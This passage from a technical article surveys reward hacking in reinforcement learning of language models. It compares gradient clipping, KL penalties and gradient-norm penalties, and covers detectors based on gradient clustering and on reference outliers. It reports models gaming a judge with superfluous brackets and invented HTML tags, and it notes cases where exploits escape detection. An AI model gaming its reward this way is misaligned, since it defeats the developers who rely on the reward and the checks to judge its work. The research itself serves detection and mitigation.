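| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Larger steps made hacking worse, which suggests clipping might help simply by shortening them. Li and colleagues did not use clipping, so their results don't test this. Adam also cancels any constant rescaling of the gradients, so with Adam, clipping could help this way only if it shrank some gradients more than others.

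Per-example clipping would probably not remove the advantage of a shared exploit. At the start of training, the gradients that raise the probability of the shared wrong answer on different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the correct answers. If clipping gives all of these gradients the same length c, the mean of the 64 gradients for the wrong answer has length 0.55c. The mean for the correct answers is less than half as long, at 0.21c, because those gradients mostly cancel out.

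Li and colleagues also compared two patches for a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One patch removed the shared mistake and the other removed the 64 separate ones, so both corrected the same number of errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy after training was 99% with the first patch and 91% with the second. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The average reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

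A KL penalty is not always a good substitute for a repair. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty nearly eliminated those answers, whereas a strong penalty kept the hack rate at its starting value and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### Does a longer gradient reveal hacking?

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that the norm of the training objective's gradient increased at about the time reward hacking began. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with a slightly larger model as the judge. The model learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell.

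Their explanation is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in score. They argue that a penalty on the gradient's length steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the average reward. In such a region, the argument goes, small changes to the response also hardly affect its reward. If the true reward also changes only gradually between similar responses, any sudden jump in the proxy reward must be an error.

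Ackermann and colleagues turned the last step into a bound. Suppose two similar responses can differ by at most D in true reward, and a share q of response pairs are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is larger than D. The proxy reward's average Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2q · (σ(K) − σ(D))²

With D = 0.5, K = 3 and q = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

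The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the model chooses them with normally distributed noise and that the proxy reward is smooth, but language models choose from a finite set of tokens. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and also acknowledge that the proxy reward can be wrong where it is flat. An exploit there would not produce a large gradient, and penalising the gradient could even encourage it.

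The gradient might grow when hacking begins simply because the model is switching from one kind of response to another, whether or not the reward has a sharp peak. Suppose a softmax chooses between exploits and honest responses, the exploits have probability p, and their reward is higher by 1. The gradient on the exploit's score is then p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99% and is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The gradient would grow in the same way if the model were discovering a better honest strategy.

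Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model. After each replacement, the gradient's length jumped while the reward rose quickly, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's error and the sharpness of the optimum fell along with the gradient's length, as their theory predicts. The gradient's length therefore gives some indication of how accurate the reward is, but it also rises during rapid learning of any kind.

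### Penalising the gradient instead of clipping it

Gradient regularisation replaces the average reward J with

J − (γ/2) · ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, which matters little because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

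The penalty can change the direction of training, while clipping the full gradient only shortens the step. With one parameter, the slope of the penalised objective is J′ · (1 − γJ″), where J′ is the slope of the average reward and J″ is the rate at which that slope changes. If J″ is greater than 1/γ, the factor in brackets is negative and training moves towards lower average reward. Clipping multiplies J′ by a positive number, so training still moves towards higher average reward.

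Suppose a narrow peak of height 1 rises from a plateau at height 0, and its sides have a slope of 10. With γ = 0.1, the penalty on the sides is 5, which is more than the peak's height, so a ditch surrounds the peak in the penalised objective. A run that starts on the plateau can't cross the ditch in small steps. With clipping at 1 instead of the penalty, the run takes ten times as many steps up the side as it would unclipped, but it reaches the same summit.

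The slope is zero at the peak, so the penalty vanishes there and does not lower the peak. The penalty mainly affects which optimum a run reaches. Clipping the exact gradient also leaves every optimum in place. Clipping noisy gradients from small batches introduces a bias that can move the point where training settles, but the new point is not necessarily flatter.

The table shows the main results in percent. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference responses, and the GSM8K figures are true accuracy.

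| Task, reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, judge model, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge model, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
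| GSM8K, rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty performed best in every row, and it helped most where the model could fool a judge. Without any penalty, the larger model's accuracy under the judge fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after.

All of these runs, including the ones that collapsed, used gradient clipping at a length of 1, so clipping at that limit was not enough to prevent hacking. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two methods, but it is weak because Ackermann and colleagues did not vary the clipping limit, run the same experiments without clipping, or test per-example clipping.

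### Where hacking is visible

Whether hacking shows up as an outlier depends on the exploit's reward and on how far it has spread.

| Stage and kind of exploit | Reward | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, with a higher reward than honest responses | The exploit is an outlier | Its own gradient is long, because its advantage is large |
| In the majority, with a higher reward | Honest responses are the outliers | The total is longest near a share of one half, then falls |
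| Same reward as an honest success | No outlier | No reliable difference between individual responses |
| Nearly universal, so all rewards are equal | No outlier | Close to zero |

The third row covers the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which exploits and honest successes both counted as correct. The two kinds of response had gradients that differed in direction but not clearly in length. Wang and colleagues scaled each response's gradient to length 1, sorted the results into two clusters and had a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each. On the logic and programming tasks, this method identified exploits with an F1 score (which reflects both missed exploits and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with about 60% for the best alternative.

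Filtering can use this information, but clipping can't because it only changes a gradient's length. Wang and colleagues stopped training on the mathematics problems at step 10, when true accuracy was 30.5%, and fine-tuned the model on correct answers that their method classified as honest. Accuracy rose to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on randomly selected correct answers. A model that continued the original training ended at 5.7%.

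The clusters became less reliable once exploits exceeded about 90% of responses, because the algorithm tends to form two groups of similar size. Clustering, like using the median reward in the group of eight, compares each response with the others in the current data.

A fixed reference avoids this problem. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared each response with responses the model had written before reinforcement learning. It measured distance in the reward model's internal representation of the text, relative to the usual spread in each direction, much as the Krasker-Welsch estimator does for inputs. A response counted as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the earlier responses would be expected to lie that far from the centre. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were usually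 far from the earlier ones, while ordinary responses stayed close to them.

The share of outliers can therefore keep rising even after exploits become the norm. The method can miss exploits that the model already used before reinforcement learning, because the reference includes them. It can also flag a good strategy that the model has just discovered, so someone still has to read the flagged responses.
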